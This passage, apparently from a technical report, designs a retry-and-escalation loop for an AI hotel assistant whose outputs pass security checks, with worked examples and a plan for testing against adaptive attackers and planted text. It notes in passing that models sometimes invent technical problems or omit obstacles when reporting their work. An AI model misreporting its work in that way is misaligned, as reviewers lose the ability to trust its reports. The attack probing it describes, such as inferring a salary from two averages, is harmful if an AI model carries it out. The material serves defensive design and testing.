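Tiffany and colleagues chose not to refer Sapien's denials to users, because that would make users responsible for enforcing the policy. Reviewing rejections can also take a lot of staff time. If the hotel has 10,000 conversations a month and 5% include a security rejection, reviewing those 500 conversations for three minutes each takes 25 hours. If one in five of them has a second rejection, reviewing only those takes five hours. Staff who see mostly harmless cases may also start approving them without reading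 closely, which is another reason to refer only the cases that need a decision.

The reviewer should see the exact action, the relevant records and the earlier rejections, all taken from the program's log. The model's own summary is less reliable because models sometimes invent technical problems or omit obstacles when they report on their work.

Tiffany and colleagues recommend a separate confirmation step for actions that are permitted but hard to undo, such as a large transfer, even if the first try passes every check.

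### One procedure, three requests

These designs can work together in the following procedure:

1. The program stores the user's verified identity and original request where neither the model nor any text it reads can change them.
2. It looks up how many security rejections this user has already had for the same goal. If the user has reached the limit, it passes the case to a person.
3. The model writes a candidate.
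4. The program runs every check on the whole candidate. A check that crashes or times out counts as a failure.
5. If the candidate passes, the program carries it out through an account that has only this user's permissions, and the loop ends.
6. If the candidate fails, the program sorts the failure by the rule that rejected it. A security rejection takes priority over any ordinary error in the same candidate.
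7. After an ordinary error, the model gets the error message and may change only the faulty part. The program then returns to step 4, for up to three tries in all.
8. After a security rejection, the program adds one to the count for this user and goal. If the policy offers an alternative, the model gets one try at writing it, which goes through step 4. If only an approval is missing, the program asks for it on a separate screen.
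9. If there is no alternative, or the tries run out, the program releases nothing. It gives a fixed refusal and explains how to contact staff.

Suppose a guest books a room for "March 3rd". The request fails the format check but passes the policy checks, so the model gets the error message and is allowed to edit the date field. The second version passes every check, including the policy checks. The repair takes one more call to the model, and the guest's count of security rejections stays at zero.

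Next, a manager asks what the receptionists earn, and the model writes a query that lists their salaries. The policy check rejects it, and the program adds one to the manager's count. The policy permits averages, so the model gets one try at a query for the average, but it may not change the filter that selects receptionists. The new query passes, and the reply states that the figure is an average so that the manager knows it answers a slightly different question. The manager's database account can read averages but not the salary column, so the first query would have failed even if the validator had missed it. The manager could still ask for the average again without Ana and use the two averages to work out her salary. To prevent this, step 4 needs a check that considers earlier queries, or the database has to add noise to its answers.

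Finally, a guest asks to see the booking of whoever had the room last week. The policy check rejects the model's query and the policy offers no alternative, so the loop ends after one try. The refusal is the same whether or not such a booking exists. Permissions depend on the guest's login, so they do not change if the guest opens a new conversation and claims to be a relative. The second rejection is added to the same count, and staff take over once the guest reaches the limit. They can contact the previous guest if there is a good reason.

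If the same guest had asked to return a scarf, the policy's alternative would have been the front desk. The program therefore has to choose alternatives based on both the request and the rule that rejected the output. This is probably the hardest part to build, because someone has to list the alternatives in advance and a model may have to decide which one fits. A wrong choice can waste a try or give the guest something unhelpful, but it should not expose the record, because the alternative goes through every check again.

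### Test attacks and legitimate recovery together

The parts of this procedure come from different systems with different tests, so their results cannot be combined into a success rate for the whole. A developer would have to test the complete loop to measure that rate.

A developer can begin testing a loop with little effort by replacing the model with scripts, as Wanscher and colleagues did. Their scripts always wrote harmful changes, always wrote correct ones, or mixed the two with invalid text. Such scripts can show whether a loop restores the earlier version, stops at its limit and releases nothing when a check crashes. If the rules are formal, the developer can also search for harmful sequences of actions that the rules permit, as Tiffany and colleagues did, without relying on a simulated attacker to find them.

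The developer should next test the loop against an adaptive attacker that reads every message a real attacker could, remembers what it learned in earlier conversations and starts again after each refusal. Hostile users and attackers who plant text need separate tests because they see different messages and control different parts of the conversation. The developer should judge whether an attack succeeded by checking the reply and any changes to the records, because the validator's verdict won't show when it has wrongly accepted an output.

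The same test needs legitimate requests that run into a security rejection. Some should have a permitted alternative, some should need an approval, and some should have no permitted version, so that stopping is the right result. Four measurements then belong in the same report:

| Measurement | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Share of attacks that have succeeded by each try, counted across conversations | Whether extra tries and messages help an attacker |
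| Share of rejected but legitimate requests that still end in a permitted result | How many tasks the protection prevents |
| Share of security rejections followed by another for the same reason | How often the loop wastes tries or allows someone to keep probing |
| Share of honest users who reach the limit or need staff | What counting and escalation cost |

A loop can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a loop that refuses everything stops every attack but also blocks every legitimate request. To find out which part of the design is responsible for a result, the developer can run the same attacks and legitimate requests with one try and with several, and with fixed and informative messages.

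Small tests can easily miss rare breaches. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attacks, all unsuccessful. Ten tries by an attacker who learns from each reply count as one attack here, because they are not independent.
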